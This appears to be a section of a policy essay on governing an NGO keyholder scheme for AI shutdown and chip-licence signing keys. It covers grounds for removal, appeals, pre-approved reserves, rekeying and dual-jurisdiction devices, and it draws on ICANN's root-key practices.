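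Every re-vetting is another chance for a critic to lose the seat, so the grounds for removal matter more than the timetable. At ICANN, findings that can count against someone include false statements, very bad references and "indications of a lack of financial responsibility". These grounds are sensible for a person who handles a root key. But a Georgian NGO with frozen accounts would look financially irresponsible, while a captured NGO with generous ministry funding would look sound.

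The grounds for removing an NGO should relate to its role as a keyholder. They could include taking instructions on whether to sign, hiding a funder, and repeatedly missing signatures without giving a reason. The rules should also bar removal for refusing to sign, being labelled a foreign agent, having an account frozen, or being convicted at home of breaking a law on foreign funding. If a government stops an NGO from working, someone else needs to sign in its place, but the NGO should keep its claim to the seat and return when it can work again.

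Critch and Krueger say that access to shutdown controls should probably be revocable "in the case of suspected abuse or security compromises". If thieves or police may have taken a signing device, the scheme has to stop accepting its signatures within hours, without waiting for proof. The NGO should keep its seat and get a new device. But removing an NGO for abuse should require proof, because a hostile government can always raise a suspicion.

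### Who may bring a case, and who hears the appeal

If any participating state can open a case to remove a keyholder, an NGO that criticises one of those states will spend its time answering allegations, as applicants to the UN's NGO committee do. ICANN's own human resources and security staff judge the results of its background checks. That arrangement suits an employer, but it would let a cluster operator dismiss a keyholder that had cost it money.

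One alternative is to let anyone submit evidence but require two keyholders from different home states to open a case, which neither of them could then decide. A government that wants to remove a critic would first have to persuade two other NGOs. Two captured keyholders could still harass an honest one, so a second case against the same NGO within a year should require new evidence. The rule is less effective at removing a captured NGO, because the other keyholders may not have noticed the capture. Former staff and disappointed donors are more likely to know, and the scheme would have to keep their names confidential.

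Appeals should go to a panel outside the home state that rules within weeks, because the home state's courts may always side with the ministry and the European Court of Human Rights ruled too late to help International Memorial. The scheme would also have to settle who signs during an appeal. Letting the accused NGO keep signing would give a captured one a reason to appeal and drag out the case, but suspending it would let a government stop a critic from signing just by getting somebody to accuse it.

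The least bad option is to let a reserve sign during the appeal, as long as the accuser has no say in which reserve it is. This takes power from a captured NGO at once, though it also suspends a critical NGO for a few weeks. If appeals had to be decided within, say, 60 days, an NGO that won would have missed eight or nine weekly signatures. A keyholder suspended for as long as Lutfiye Zudiyeva's two appeals took in Moscow would have missed 43.

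### Reserves approved in advance

Five of the twelve backups IANA has approved in advance are American, and three are Dutch. The present officers at each site come from seven different countries, but filling several vacancies from this list could easily change that. A keyholder scheme would have to vet the backups as part of the panel, and repeat the check on shared funders and home states for every order in which they might step in.

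If reserves fill vacancies in a fixed order, a government can't pick a friendly one, but it could keep removing keyholders until a friendly reserve came up. Suppose two of the five keyholders are already friendly to it, and there are five reserves, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured. By removing each newcomer who isn't friendly, the government has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance, about 41 per cent, of getting a third friendly keyholder. To limit this, the scheme could allow one contested removal a year and then leave the seat empty with the threshold unchanged.

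Reserves also need working keys. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends simple storage, such as a bank deposit box, for the shares that unlock the backup. Each holder sends in a yearly photograph of the share with a secret phrase, and if more than one share goes missing, IANA starts planning to split the key again. For ordinary ceremonies, IANA invites more than the three officers it needs, in case a flight is late. An AI scheme could give each reserve a device that stays inactive until the seat falls vacant. But every extra device is another that could be stolen, and the same worry was raised at ICANN's workshop about adding a third root-key facility.

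In Petrie's firmware design, replacing a keyholder requires a software update, because the chip's built-in software contains the public key it uses to check licences. The manufacturer signs that software, so the manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, could bypass all the rules above and replace an NGO without a hearing.

If the keyholders instead hold shares of one private key, they can split the key again without touching the chips. But the old shares still work together, so three former keyholders who kept theirs, or a government that seized three, could sign as before. Everyone has to destroy their old shares, and a removed NGO has little reason to cooperate.

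### A second jurisdiction

Naming a successor body abroad in advance helps a critic a good deal, although the successor's staff may still have families at home. It can also help a captured NGO, because a funder is easier to hide in a country with weak disclosure rules. Re-vetting would have to treat the NGO and its successor as one body.

An NGO with devices in two countries has to choose whether one device is enough to sign or both are needed. Suppose each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of seizing the device in its territory, and can make a seized device sign or stay silent. If one device is enough, there is a 19 per cent chance that a signature can be forced and a 1 per cent chance that the NGO can be stopped from signing. If both are needed, those chances are 1 per cent and 19 per cent.

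The main risk in a 3-of-3 scheme is that a keyholder doesn't respond, so each keyholder should be able to sign with either of its two devices. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the other two can sign without an unresponsive NGO, so a forged signature is the greater danger and requiring both devices makes more sense.
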